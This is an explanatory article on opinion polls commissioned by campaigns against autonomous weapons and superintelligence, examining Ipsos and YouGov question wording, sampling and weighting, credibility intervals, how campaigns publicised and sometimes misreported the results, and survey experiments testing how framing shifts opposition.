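# Opinion polls commissioned by campaigns against killer robots and superintelligence

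## Why do campaigns to ban a technology pay for opinion polls?

A commissioned poll is a survey that an organisation with a stake in the result pays for, usually hiring an outside firm such as Ipsos or YouGov to run it. Companies, parties and pressure groups have bought such polls for decades. Polls are especially useful to groups that want a technology banned before it spreads. Much of the harm these groups warn of has not happened yet, so they have few victims to bring before a committee, and diplomats and legislators make the decision. A majority in a poll lets campaigners claim to speak for more people than their own members.

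Two campaigns have relied on polls in this way. One wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. The other campaign wants to stop companies building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### The two campaigns

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in October 2012 and now has more than 300 member organisations in over 75 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021, and a committee of twelve non-governmental groups, including Amnesty International, leads it now. It first sought a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, but now asks for a treaty that would prohibit some of them, especially those that target people, and regulate others. The main forum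 is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia blocked the start of treaty negotiations this way in November 2018. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that eight years later the Campaign counted 98 states as supporting or open to negotiating binding rules, but US and Russian opposition still prevented a negotiating mandate. The Campaign therefore already has many governments on its side but lacks a few military powers. It also lobbies national parliaments and the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority, though they are not binding.

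The push against superintelligence has no single coalition behind it. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 with staff in the US and Europe, launched a public statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition and released a national US poll alongside it (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). In Britain the leading group is ControlAI, a non-profit that briefs members of parliament individually. By May 2026 it reported 125 signatories to a statement asking for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, a milder request than a ban, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. ControlAI also drafted a bill for a ban, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, and more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter supporting it. The government opposes it (Stan, 2026,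 *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed to ban superintelligence, pause work on advanced AI and create a federal AI department, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The movement mostly has to persuade US and UK lawmakers, all of whom except the peers face voters.

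### How a commissioned poll is made

The client typically brings the polling firm a topic and often some draft questions. The firm edits the questions, puts them to respondents, adjusts the answers and hands back tables. The client then usually decides what to publish and when. Control over publication may matter as much as the drafting, because a campaign can leave a disappointing result unpublished and few outsiders will ever know. The firm's name is much better evidence that the fieldwork was sound than that somebody neutral chose the question. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) names the Campaign as the client for the 2020–21 survey and prints the full wording. Readers can judge the wording, but Ipsos did not state who wrote it.

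Respondents in such surveys mostly come from an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys. Ipsos interviewed 20,505 adults in 28 countries, about 1,000 in each of twelve countries and 500 in each of the other sixteen. Ipsos says its samples in eighteen of the countries represent the general adult population under 75. In the other ten, including China, India and Russia, respondents were more urban, more educated or richer than the general population.

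Weighting corrects part of this. Suppose people over 50 make up 40% of a country's adults but only 30% of a poll's respondents. The firm counts each older person's answer 1.33 times and each younger person's answer 0.86 times. If 70% of the older group and 50% of the younger group oppose a weapon, the raw result is 56% and the weighted result is 58%. The method works only on traits that the firm has measured and can compare with census figures, such as age, sex, region and education. It cannot correct for other differences between the panel and the population, such as how comfortable people are with computers.

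That limit is the reason pollsters treat the error figures for online polls differently. The margin of error is, in the plain definition of Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, the range in which the true answer probably falls. For a simple random sample of $n$ people, the usual 95% margin is at most

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

which for 1,000 people comes to 3.1 percentage points. If a pollster drew many such samples, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. The calculation requires everyone in the population to have a known chance of selection. Online panels fail this requirement, as the firm's Canadian arm conceded in Ipsos Reid's *Credibility Intervals for Online Polling*: people opt in, and anyone without internet access has no chance of selection at all.

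Ipsos therefore publishes a "credibility interval" instead, a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true figure if the analyst's model is right. The method comes from Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts with a prior belief about the answer and updates it with the survey data. The crucial assumption is that, after weighting, people's willingness to take online surveys is unrelated to the opinion the survey measures. That may not hold for questions about AI. People who answer surveys online may well like technology more than others of the same age and schooling, in which case the polls would understate opposition, but there is no way to tell from the poll's own data.

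The prior brings no outside knowledge into the published figures to deal with such problems. Ipsos Reid's method starts from a flat prior, which treats every possible percentage as equally likely, and assumes an evenly split result. It then multiplies the variance by 1.3 to allow for weighting. With samples of this size, this makes the classical margin almost exactly 14% wider, so the margin for 1,000 people rises from 3.1 points to 3.5, and the margin for 500 people is 5.0. Ipsos attached these margins to the killer-robot survey. They account only for chance variation between samples and the added variance from weighting.

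The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the US pollsters' professional body, warned in *Understanding a “credibility interval”* (2012) that the public should not rely on credibility intervals as it does on margins of error, because there is no easy way to validate the model behind them. AAPOR also acknowledged that random samples have got worse because so many people now refuse to take part, so the difference in reliability is one of degree. With either measure, precision falls quickly in small groups. In a US poll of 1,003 adults, Ipsos (2022) gave an interval of 3.8 points for the whole sample and 11.1 points for the 116 political independents in it. Comparing polls over time adds more uncertainty. If two separate samples of 500 are each accurate to 5 points, a change of less than about 7 points could be noise.

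None of these intervals covers the effect of the question itself. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of research mostly from North America and Europe, warn that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. Four terms help in reading the polls:

- A preamble is the text respondents read before a question, which supplies facts or arguments. Ipsos, for example, told people that the United Nations was reviewing these weapons before asking how they felt about them.
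- Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with whatever a survey puts forward. Someone might agree that governments should ban superintelligence and, in another survey, agree that companies should be free to build it.
- A non-attitude is an answer made up on the spot. A person who first meets the word "superintelligence" in the questionnaire may still tick "oppose".
- Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with others. A voter can dislike killer robots intensely and still choose a candidate on the price of food.

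A question's preamble, respondents' tendency to agree, or answers from people with no real opinion can change the percentage a campaign announces. Salience, or how much people care about the issue, doesn't change the percentage but affects how much it matters to a politician. Most AI surveys measure opinion better than its consequences. In a database of about 1,800 survey questions, Dreksler and colleagues found that the vast majority concern what people know or believe, rather than what they feel or do.

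### Four routes from a poll to a policy

Campaigns can use polls as legal or moral evidence. Public opinion has an unusual role in the laws of war because the Martens Clause invokes the "dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty rule applies. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) told CCW delegates in Geneva that the public "strongly objects" to machines selecting targets without meaningful human control, and called this an affront to the "principles of humanity". A year later, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) gave delegates detailed survey findings, including that more women than men were undecided about a ban. The superintelligence campaign has no comparable legal clause, but the prohibition demanded by the Future of Life Institute would end only after broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". A poll showing that the public is unwilling therefore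 supports the proposal and is also evidence that one of its conditions for ending the prohibition is unmet.

Polls also make news, because a new percentage gives editors something to report when a campaign's demand hasn't changed. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) is typical, with the figure at the front of the headline. Press coverage can affect policy only indirectly, in that it keeps an issue in front of officials and may recruit supporters. Headlines are also too short to include a question's preamble, so the number tends to be reported without the wording that produced it.

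Polls can also work less visibly, by changing what politicians believe about voters. A legislator who assumes that the public is indifferent to AI, or keen on it, may change position after learning otherwise. Dreksler and colleagues point to climate change research that compares actual support for action with the support people perceive, and suggest similar work on AI. Human Rights Watch made a related appeal when it stressed that majorities in Russia, the UK and the US opposed autonomous weapons, while their governments had worked against a ban. A poll can only have this effect if the politician was wrong about voters and believes the result. Campaign sponsorship makes a poll harder to believe, which is probably one reason campaigns pay a well-known firm when they could run a cheaper survey themselves.

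Finally, campaigns can use a poll to warn politicians that they could lose votes. Days before the US elections of November 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems. Such a warning is only credible if voters care enough about the issue for it to affect their vote. It also matters more to members of Congress and the House of Commons, who can lose their seats, than to diplomats at the CCW, who answer to their ministries, or to the government of Russia, which is under little pressure from public opinion.

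### Three tests of influence

Campaigns have an interest in crediting their polls with any success, and officials seldom explain what changed their minds. Three observable signs can help to show whether polls moved a government:

1. Officials cite the poll when they explain their position.
2. The position changes after the poll appears.
3. Places with larger majorities act more than places with smaller ones.

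Passing any one of these tests is weak evidence that a poll influenced a decision. An official who cites a poll may have decided long before and be looking for support, and a minister from a country that already favours a treaty risks nothing by quoting the Campaign's figures. Not mentioning a poll is little evidence that it had no influence, because a politician worried about losing votes has good reason not to admit it.

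Campaigns commission polls when debate on an issue is already changing, so a shift that follows a poll may be due more to a war, a new government or an alarming new AI system than to the poll. Sometimes the order of events rules out a poll as the cause. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026) reported Sanders's proposal on 3 September 2026, and the Common Dreams story about a poll showing voter support for the resulting bill appeared a week later. That poll asked about the proposal, so it cannot have prompted it, although earlier polls might have.

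Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret. Countries where the public is most opposed to autonomous weapons may also produce few weapons, so their governments give up little by supporting a ban. A government that campaigns for a treaty can also persuade its own citizens, in which case policy shapes opinion. And with only 500 to 1,000 respondents per country, a gap of a few points may be noise.

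The tests are much more informative in combination. The most persuasive case would be a government that had resisted a ban, changed its position soon after a poll, and gave the poll as a reason, while similar governments whose publics were less opposed to the technology kept their positions. The positions of individual governments and legislators are a fairer measure of influence than whether a ban has passed. Under the CCW's consensus rule, dozens of states could change their positions without producing a treaty, and in Britain private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law, as Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes.

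## What did the Ipsos surveys on killer robots ask, and what did they find?

Ipsos surveyed the public about autonomous weapons in January 2017, in late 2018 and over the winter of 2020–21, asking almost the same question each time. In each survey, about six in ten respondents opposed using the weapons in war, and between a fifth and a quarter supported it.

| | January 2017 | Nov–Dec 2018 | Nov 2020–Jan 2021 |
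|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 24 | 26 | 28 |
| Respondents | 11,500 | 18,795 | 20,505 |
| Ages | 16–64 | 16–64 | 16–74 |
| Oppose | 56% | 61% | 61% |
| Support | 24% | 22% | 21% |
| Unsure | 19% | 17% | 17% |

In a few countries, including the United States and Canada, Ipsos interviewed nobody under 18. The number of countries in the 2017 survey is slightly uncertain because Ipsos wrote of 25 but listed 24. The campaign's comparisons use the 23 countries that Ipsos polled again in 2018.

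### The wording, clause by clause

Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of...* (2019) contains the full text of the second wave's question, which Ipsos reused in the third. Respondents first read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of the weapons. This was accurate, since CCW members had been discussing them in Geneva since 2014. But someone new to the subject would also learn that an international body saw enough of a problem to hold a review, and could guess from "legal and moral" what the problem might be. A review isn't a condemnation, though, and "strategic" suggests that the weapons could be useful to an army.

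The survey then defined the weapons as "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention", which is close to the definition diplomats and campaigners use. It leaves out the person who switches the weapon on, chooses where it operates and decides what sort of thing it may attack. Some ship-defence guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles arguably fit it, and a respondent who pictured a robot hunting people through a city was reacting to something quite different.

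The preamble then contrasted these weapons with present-day drones, "where humans select and attack targets". This clarification was useful because without it many people would probably have answered about the armed drones they had seen on the news. It also meant that respondents read about the absence of human control twice just before answering.

Finally, Ipsos asked how people felt about "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war". They could support it strongly or somewhat, oppose it strongly or somewhat, or say they were not sure. Ipsos did not ask about developing, making or owning the weapons, or about their use by police and border guards. It did not specify whose army would use them or against whom. It also did not mention a treaty, so someone could oppose using the weapons in war and still think a ban would not work.

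The preamble is fairly restrained for a campaign's poll. It makes no explicit argument for either side, and doesn't mention sparing soldiers' lives, keeping up with an enemy, or machines killing civilians by mistake. The answers therefore capture a first reaction to a description, and only survey experiments can test how well that reaction holds up against arguments. Human Rights Watch acknowledged in *Heed the Call*, its 2018 report on the Martens Clause, that the nature of the questions can influence poll responses.

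The first wave was worded slightly differently. Ipsos stated in 2021 that respondents to all three surveys had read the same text, but Mines Action Canada's *New poll indicates that 55% of Canadians oppose autonomous weapons systems* quotes different wording from 2017. That year, Ipsos asked about "autonomous weapons systems" that "are capable" of attacking independently. In 2018 it added the word "lethal" in two places and changed "are" to "would be". Human Rights Watch acknowledged at the time that the new poll "slightly revises the question". These changes matter for the trend discussed below.

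### Who paid for the first wave?

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the second and third waves, and Ipsos named it as the client both times. The evidence conflicts on whether the campaign also commissioned the 2017 wave. Ipsos' original release, *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, names no client and describes the survey as a monthly one that Ipsos runs on its online panel. Mines Action Canada, a co-founder of the campaign, welcomed the result as a finding that Ipsos had released, without suggesting that the campaign had paid for it. Human Rights Watch also mentioned no sponsor when it cited the poll in *Heed the Call*.

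However, *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a talk at a Stanford University workshop in October 2019 in which a speaker from the campaign listed the 2017 Ipsos survey among the polls it had commissioned, along with the 2018 wave and the YouGov poll. A speaker from the campaign should know, but the summary is brief and second-hand, and could easily have grouped the three polls together by mistake. It is therefore unclear whether the campaign paid for the 2017 survey.

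Whoever paid for the survey, the release doesn't read like a campaign document. Ipsos put American support in the headline, although opponents outnumbered supporters both in the United States and overall. The campaign's later releases lead with opposition. Ipsos also highlighted that 45% of American men supported using the weapons, compared with 23% of American women.

### Opponents and their reasons

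Opposition varies widely between countries, although the average has been steady. In 2018 it ranged from 37% in India to 78% in Turkey, with South Korea and Hungary both at 74%. In the 2020–21 wave it ranged from 36% in India to 76% in Sweden, followed by Turkey at 73%. India is the only country where supporters outnumbered opponents in all three waves, with 60% of respondents supporting use of the weapons in 2017, 50% in 2018 and 56% in 2020. The Indian samples were not representative, so these figures may not reflect what most Indians think.

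Several of the national majorities are narrow. Ipsos's usual interval for a sample of 1,000 is 3.5 points, but the small print of the 2018 results also gives wider intervals that allow for the effect of weighting in that survey (5 points for a sample of 1,000 and 6.5 points for 500). In the United States 52% opposed the weapons, so Ipsos could not be sure on either set of intervals that most Americans were opposed. In Britain 54% did, which is a clear majority on the usual intervals but not on the wider ones. It's much safer to say that opponents outnumbered supporters, since only 24% of Americans and 21% of Britons were in favour.

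Opposition varied more by age than by sex. In 2018, 62% of women and 60% of men were opposed. Men were more likely to be in favour (26%, compared with 18% of women), and women were more likely to be unsure. In the third wave, 69% of people aged 50 to 74 were opposed, compared with 54% of those under 35.

In 2018 and 2020 Ipsos also asked about reasons, but only of people who had said they were opposed. They chose from a list and could tick several items. In 2018 the results were:

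- 66% chose "They'd cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill"
- 54% chose that the weapons would be unaccountable
- 45% chose technical failures
- 21% chose that they would be illegal
- 10% chose that they would be too expensive

The 2020 figures for the top three were 66%, 53% and 42%, with illegality at 24%.

The moral objection is the only item on that list that includes an argument, which may have helped it come first. Ipsos asked opponents which of the listed things concerned them, without asking for a ranking, though the campaign and its members tended to describe the result as what concerned opponents "the most". The 66% is a share of opponents only, equal to about 40% of everybody interviewed in 2018 (0.66 × 0.61). Ipsos didn't ask the fifth of people who favoured the weapons for their reasons.

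### Did opposition grow?

When the second wave came out in January 2019, the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, said that public sentiment was "hardening". The average had risen from 56% to 61% in under two years. Such a rise could happen in several ways without anybody changing their mind, and some of them are easy to check.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. An average over many countries is much more precise than any one national figure, because the errors partly cancel out. If each of $k$ countries has a margin of $m$ points, and the errors are independent, the average has a margin of

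$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{k}}$$

With 23 countries and a margin of error of about 6 points in each, the margin for their average is about 1.3 points, and the margin for the difference between two such averages is about 1.8 points. A rise of 5 points is much larger than that.

A change in the list of countries doesn't explain the rise either. Ipsos added Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands in 2018, but mean opposition that year was 61.0% both across all 26 countries and across the 23 that were also in the earlier wave. Opposition was above the mean in two of the added countries (73% and 68%) and below it in Israel (41%). The age range was the same in both waves.

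Most of the rise in opposition came from a few countries, however. A 5-point rise in a 23-country average requires a net gain of about 115 points, and 96 of those came from China (up 24), Turkey (up 21), France, Poland and Hungary (up 13 each) and South Korea (up 12). The other seventeen countries gained about one point on average. Without China and Turkey, the rise would have been about 3 points. Opposition fell in nine countries, most sharply in Russia, which had been the most opposed in 2017. Both Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots* listed the substantial falls next to the gains and noted that some of the gains were within the margin of error.

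Some national figures then reversed direction. The table gives the percentage opposed in eight countries. Most of the 2017 figures are the 2018 results minus the changes that Human Rights Watch reported.

| Country | 2017 | 2018 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36 | 60 | 53 |
| Turkey | 57 | 78 | 73 |
| France | 46 | 59 | 47 |
| South Korea | 62 | 74 | 65 |
| Russia | 69 | 59 | 58 |
| Brazil | 52 | 46 | 62 |
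| Sweden | 62 | 71 | 76 |
| United States | 45 | 52 | 55 |

One in eight French adults probably did not turn against killer robots in 2018 and then change their minds by 2020. The swings are too large to be chance in samples of 1,000, so they probably reflect something the published intervals don't cover, such as a change in that month's panel or in the translation. A real shift is more likely in Sweden and the United States, where opposition rose both times.

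Across the 26 countries surveyed in both 2018 and 2020, average opposition to the weapons barely changed, moving from 61.0% to 61.2%. It rose in 13 countries, fell in 11 and stayed the same in 2. Even the small overall rise may come from a change in the sample, because Ipsos raised the upper age limit from 64 to 74 and older people are more opposed. If people aged 65 to 74 made up a tenth of the new sample, and 71% of them opposed the weapons compared with 60% of everyone younger, including them would raise the total from 60% to 61.1%. On these assumed but plausible numbers, opposition among people under 65 would have fallen slightly. Human Rights Watch described the 2018 poll as "identical" to the new one despite the change in age limit.

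The publicity for the third wave was also less even-handed about the changes. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong* included a section on growth since 2017 that named the six countries with the largest gains since 2018, beginning with Brazil (up 16), Israel (up 12) and Japan (up 11). The section named none of the countries where opposition had fallen, among them France (down 12), the Netherlands and South Korea (down 9 each), and China and Colombia (down 7 each). Readers could work out these falls from the full list of national results further down, but they would first have to find the 2018 figures.

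Opposition rose between 2017 and 2018, when the question's wording changed, and then stayed flat. Adding "lethal" could plausibly have moved a few people from "not sure" or "somewhat support" into opposition, and the effect would have persisted in 2020 because Ipsos kept the new wording. A real change in opinion between 2017 and 2018 would produce the same pattern. Telling these explanations apart would require a survey that gave each wording to a random half of its sample. The three waves are therefore weak evidence that opposition is growing, though they are good evidence that it is widespread in the countries surveyed.

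### From national figures to "three in five people"

The 61% is a country average: Ipsos adds up the national percentages and divides by the number of countries, so Sweden counts for as much as India. This is a reasonable way to describe a typical country. It isn't an estimate of what share of the people living in those countries oppose the weapons. For that, each national figure $p_i$ has to count in proportion to the population $N_i$:

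$$\frac{\sum N_i\,p_i}{\sum N_i}$$

An average that counts each country equally can differ widely from one weighted by population. In the 2020–21 wave, 76% of Swedish respondents and 36% of Indian respondents opposed killer robots. The equal-country average of the two is 56%, but the population-weighted average is 36.3%, because India has about 1.4 billion people and Sweden about 10 million.

The formula gives about 51% opposed, instead of 61%, when applied to all 28 countries in the campaign's list with rough population figures for 2020. China and India together hold about three-fifths of the people in those countries, and opposition in both is below the average. The 51% figure has its own weakness, because it depends heavily on the unrepresentative Chinese and Indian samples. Still, it shows that "more than three in five people" is true of the average country but probably not of the countries'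 combined population. Ipsos warned in a later release that its country average is "not intended to suggest a total result".

The totals published for the third wave also differ, with Ipsos giving 61% and the campaign and Human Rights Watch giving 62%. The 28 national figures in the campaign's own release average 61.4%, which is closer to Ipsos's total. The campaign gave the sample as "nearly 19,000" people, while Ipsos gave 20,505. Ipsos's list of samples includes Saudi Arabia, which is missing from the campaign's results, and omits Colombia, where Ipsos reports 500 interviews. These discrepancies don't change the overall findings, but they suggest that nobody checked the numbers very carefully before publishing them.

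A larger figure came from a change of denominator. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that 75% of people with an opinion were opposed. The arithmetic is simple. With 62% opposed, 21% in favour and 17% unsure, leaving out the unsure gives

$$\frac{62}{62+21} = 74.7\%$$

Leaving out respondents without a view is reasonable if the reader knows that this excludes about one in six. Using Ipsos's 61%, the share opposed among the remaining respondents is 74%. The English press release described them as "those with a firm opinion", which overstates the data because they include everyone who only "somewhat" supported or opposed the weapons. In Canada in 2017, for example, 34% were strongly opposed and 21% somewhat opposed, so more than a third of Canadian opponents had chosen the milder answer. In its longer analysis, Human Rights Watch added that opponents outnumbered supporters by "more than three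 times", but the ratio from its own figures is 2.95.

### Two polls with different questions

In October 2019 the campaign hired YouGov to survey people in Belgium, Finland, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. According to Human Rights Watch (2019), YouGov asked whether their country "should work towards an international ban" on "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Overall, 73% said yes, 13% said no, and 14% didn't know or preferred not to answer. Support was highest in Ireland (81%) and the Netherlands (80%) and lowest in Finland (60%), where 28% gave neither answer. YouGov interviewed about 1,000 people in most of the countries, 2,047 in Germany, and 500 each in Ireland and Switzerland.

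This question is closer to what the campaign wants from governments, and it is easier to agree with. The published wording has no preamble or definition, so people who had never heard of such weapons had to guess what they were from the name. "Work towards" commits a country to very little. A yes-or-no question about banning something "lethal" also leaves plenty of room for acquiescence, the tendency to say yes whatever the question. YouGov did not ask whether people would still want a ban if Russia or China stayed outside it.

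The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *New European poll shows public favour banning killer robots* acknowledged that YouGov and Ipsos had measured different things, but argued that comparing them showed "a clear and growing desire" to deal with the weapons. In the six countries covered by both the YouGov poll and the Ipsos surveys before and after it, an average of 67% opposed use in 2018, 75% favoured a ban in 2019, and 65% opposed use in 2020. The apparent growth disappeared when the 2020 survey asked about use again. In the Netherlands, the figures were 68%, 80% and 59%.

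An older Belgian poll supports the same reading. Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* reports that in July 2018, 60% of about 1,000 Belgians agreed that their country should back international efforts to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, and 23% disagreed. Fifteen months later, YouGov found 71% of Belgians in favour of working towards a ban. The 11-point difference may reflect a change in opinion, but the two polls also differed in wording and sample, and Belgian opposition to *use* in the Ipsos surveys rose by only 3 points between 2018 and 2020.

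Ipsos polled people on the subject again in 2024, this time for Lex International. According to *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024), Ipsos interviewed 20,025 adults between 20 September and 4 October and asked about development as well as use, which would fill one of the gaps in the earlier question. The poll did not include Russia, which had been in all three earlier waves. The release describes the method in detail but gives no percentages, and neither the questionnaire it links to nor a table of results is readily available. The poll therefore can't show whether opinion has changed since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine made drones a routine part of war.

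### How the campaign publicised the results

The campaign timed the YouGov release for diplomats. CCW members met in Geneva from 13 to 15 November 2019 and were due to decide on the last day whether to continue their talks on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch published the poll on the first day, when two of its staff were also briefing delegates at the UN. The campaign chose the countries just as deliberately. All ten governments agreed that humans should keep control over the use of force, but none was working for a new treaty. A large majority at home might embarrass such governments, and Wareham told them that a ban would be "politically savvy" as well as morally necessary.

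The national figures were the most useful part of each survey for campaigning, because local campaigners could compare them with their own government's position and local newspapers could lead with them. Mines Action Canada used the Canadian figure of 55% in 2017 to demand that the government "catch up to the citizens". Swissinfo's *Poll: most Swiss support ban on killer robots* opened with the finding that about seven in ten Swiss people wanted their country to support a ban, and gave the ten-country totals further down. In the 2018 survey, opposition was highest in Turkey, which gave the Turkish news site Bianet a local story.

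Amnesty International's *Public opposition to killer robots grows while states continue to drag their feet* (2019) used the second wave to argue that the states blocking a ban were "totally out of step with public opinion". It named Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States as the countries that had refused to support treaty negotiations in November 2018. It quoted majorities against the weapons in the other three countries but gave no figure for Israel, where Ipsos had found 41% opposed and 41% in favour. Human Rights Watch and the campaign did print the Israeli result, in their lists of countries without a majority. By the third wave, Israeli opposition had reached 53%, and the campaign added Israel to its list of weapons-developing countries whose publics disagreed with their governments.

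The most consequential error was to report that people opposed the *development* of the weapons, when Ipsos had asked about their *use* in war. In January 2019 Human Rights Watch, Amnesty and the campaign all opened their releases by announcing that more than three in five people opposed development. Further down, Human Rights Watch and the campaign gave the correct description, while Amnesty repeated "development" next to the 61% figure. A person might want no army ever to use such weapons and still want their own country to develop them, as a deterrent or to learn how to defend against them. The campaign was seeking a ban on development at the time, so the error made the poll look like an endorsement of its whole demand.

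Journalists repeated the mistake and sometimes added to it. Bianet copied the opening sentence almost word for word. Common Dreams (2019) wrote that the global population "overwhelmingly opposes" developing killer robots and that three in five respondents were "vehemently against" them, although the total Ipsos published combined strong and mild opposition. By February 2021 Human Rights Watch and the campaign had corrected their opening sentences to refer to *using* the weapons, but a few lines later the campaign still wrote of steady public sentiment "against the development of killer robots".

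## Does opposition to killer robots hold when the question changes?

The Ipsos surveys recorded people's first reaction to a short description of the weapons. Academic researchers have tested whether that reaction changes with the name of the weapons, the military situation or the information given about accuracy, mostly in survey experiments that randomly assign people to one version. Changing the name made almost no difference, but support rose from a tiny minority to a majority when people were told that the machine was less likely to mistake civilians for fighters.

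### Changing the name

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed 1,000 American adults through YouGov in May 2013, a few weeks after the campaign's public launch. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter 2013) includes the full wording. Respondents first read that humans pilot drones remotely, "but several nations are developing robotic weapons" that make targeting and firing decisions on their own. They then said how they felt about the trend toward using such weapons in war. 55% were opposed (39% strongly), 26% were in favour and 18% were not sure. The margin of error was 3.6 points.

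Critics at the time accused the campaign of using the phrase "killer robots" to frighten people. Carpenter tested whether the wording affected answers by splitting the sample at random. In the first question, half read about "robotic weapons" and half about "lethal robots". A second question asked about support for a campaign seeking a treaty that would require human involvement in all decisions to kill. Half the sample read a neutral description of this campaign, and the other half read its name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Carpenter reported on the international affairs blog Duck of Minerva that the differences in answers were small and within the margin of error.

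The test was good enough to rule out a large effect but not a small one. With two groups of 500, the margin for the difference between them is at least

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{500}+\frac{0.25}{500}} = 0.062$$

or 6.2 percentage points. Average opposition in the Ipsos surveys rose by 5 points after Ipsos added the word "lethal", and Carpenter's test could easily have missed an effect of that size. Both halves of the sample also read the same explanation that no human would be in the loop, which left the name little to add. A headline about "killer robots" with no explanation might have more influence.

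More people were unsure about the treaty question than about the weapons: 53% supported the campaign, 19% opposed it and 28% were not sure. Carpenter also asked people to explain their views on the weapons in their own words. In Duck of Minerva's *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013), she quoted several "not sure" respondents who wrote that the idea sounded dangerous or like something they would oppose, and she concluded that most of the undecided would prefer caution. This suggests the 55% may understate the unease, although that depends on how she interpreted the comments.

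Opposition was higher still among active-duty military personnel (73%) and veterans (63%), according to the university's press release, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013). The sample of 1,000 probably included few active-duty personnel, so the 73% figure is very rough. It is still interesting because these personnel might have to fight alongside the weapons, and supporters of the weapons most often wanted to protect the troops.

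### Adding a military reason

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, published an experiment in 2016 that tested how much opposition would remain after people read arguments for the weapons. One group answered a version of Carpenter's question with no added context. In this group, 48% were opposed, 38% were in favour and 15% were unsure, according to Carpenter in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). Other groups read about situations in which the weapons would protect US troops, or read that the weapons were more effective, or no more effective, than the alternatives.

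Horowitz reports in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that support rose significantly when the weapons seemed more necessary. How far opposition fell is less clear from the debate that followed. Carpenter pointed out that 50% of respondents remained opposed even after reading about the advantages. But 48% were opposed in the group given no context, so the 50% figure can't come from the version of the question that changed opinion most.

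Horowitz used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit and did not necessarily resemble the population. He was somewhat reassured that the group given no context leaned the same way as Carpenter's respondents, but support in that group was 12 points higher than in Carpenter's survey.

The experiment also tested arguments on only one side. Carpenter complained that no group read about the weapons killing civilians by mistake or malfunctioning. Horowitz acknowledged that he had not included a version in which the weapons were worse than the alternatives, and suspected that it would have increased opposition. He explained that because Carpenter had already found widespread opposition, he wanted to see whether favourable conditions could weaken it. That is a reasonable purpose, but the experiment therefore can't show how far opposition might rise.

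### Is a bare question more neutral?

Carpenter and Horowitz disagreed more about method than about the results. Horowitz argued that a question without context doesn't separate opposition to autonomy from opposition to weapons in general. Someone who dislikes all weapons will say they oppose autonomous weapons, even if the autonomy makes no difference to them. Many respondents also know so little about the subject that their answers may not reflect real opinions. People will form their views while politicians, military officers and campaigners argue about the weapons, so an experiment that supplies some of those arguments may be a better guide to later public opinion.

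Carpenter replied that context can lead people to an answer. She wrote that Horowitz would have been the first to object if a survey had opened by describing robots running amok and slaughtering civilians. In her view, researchers should ask a plain question and let respondents supply the context when they explain their answers.

A made-up example from Millar and Moon, in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, supports her worry. They imagine asking whether a government should develop "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. People could answer without knowing what a phased cyclotron is, because they have opinions about terrorism. A question about using autonomous weapons to save soldiers' lives has the same weakness, since almost any new weapon might save soldiers' lives. Millar and Moon add that mentioning enemies or dead soldiers could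 make respondents angry, and so more willing to approve whatever weapon is proposed. Their evidence comes from psychology experiments on other subjects. In one, people who had watched a bully beat up a teenager recommended harsher punishments in an unrelated case.

Millar and Moon don't think a question with no description of the technology is neutral either. People may rely on what they have seen in films, an effect the two call "Terminator bias". They propose describing what is distinctive about the technology and leaving out uses it shares with other weapons.

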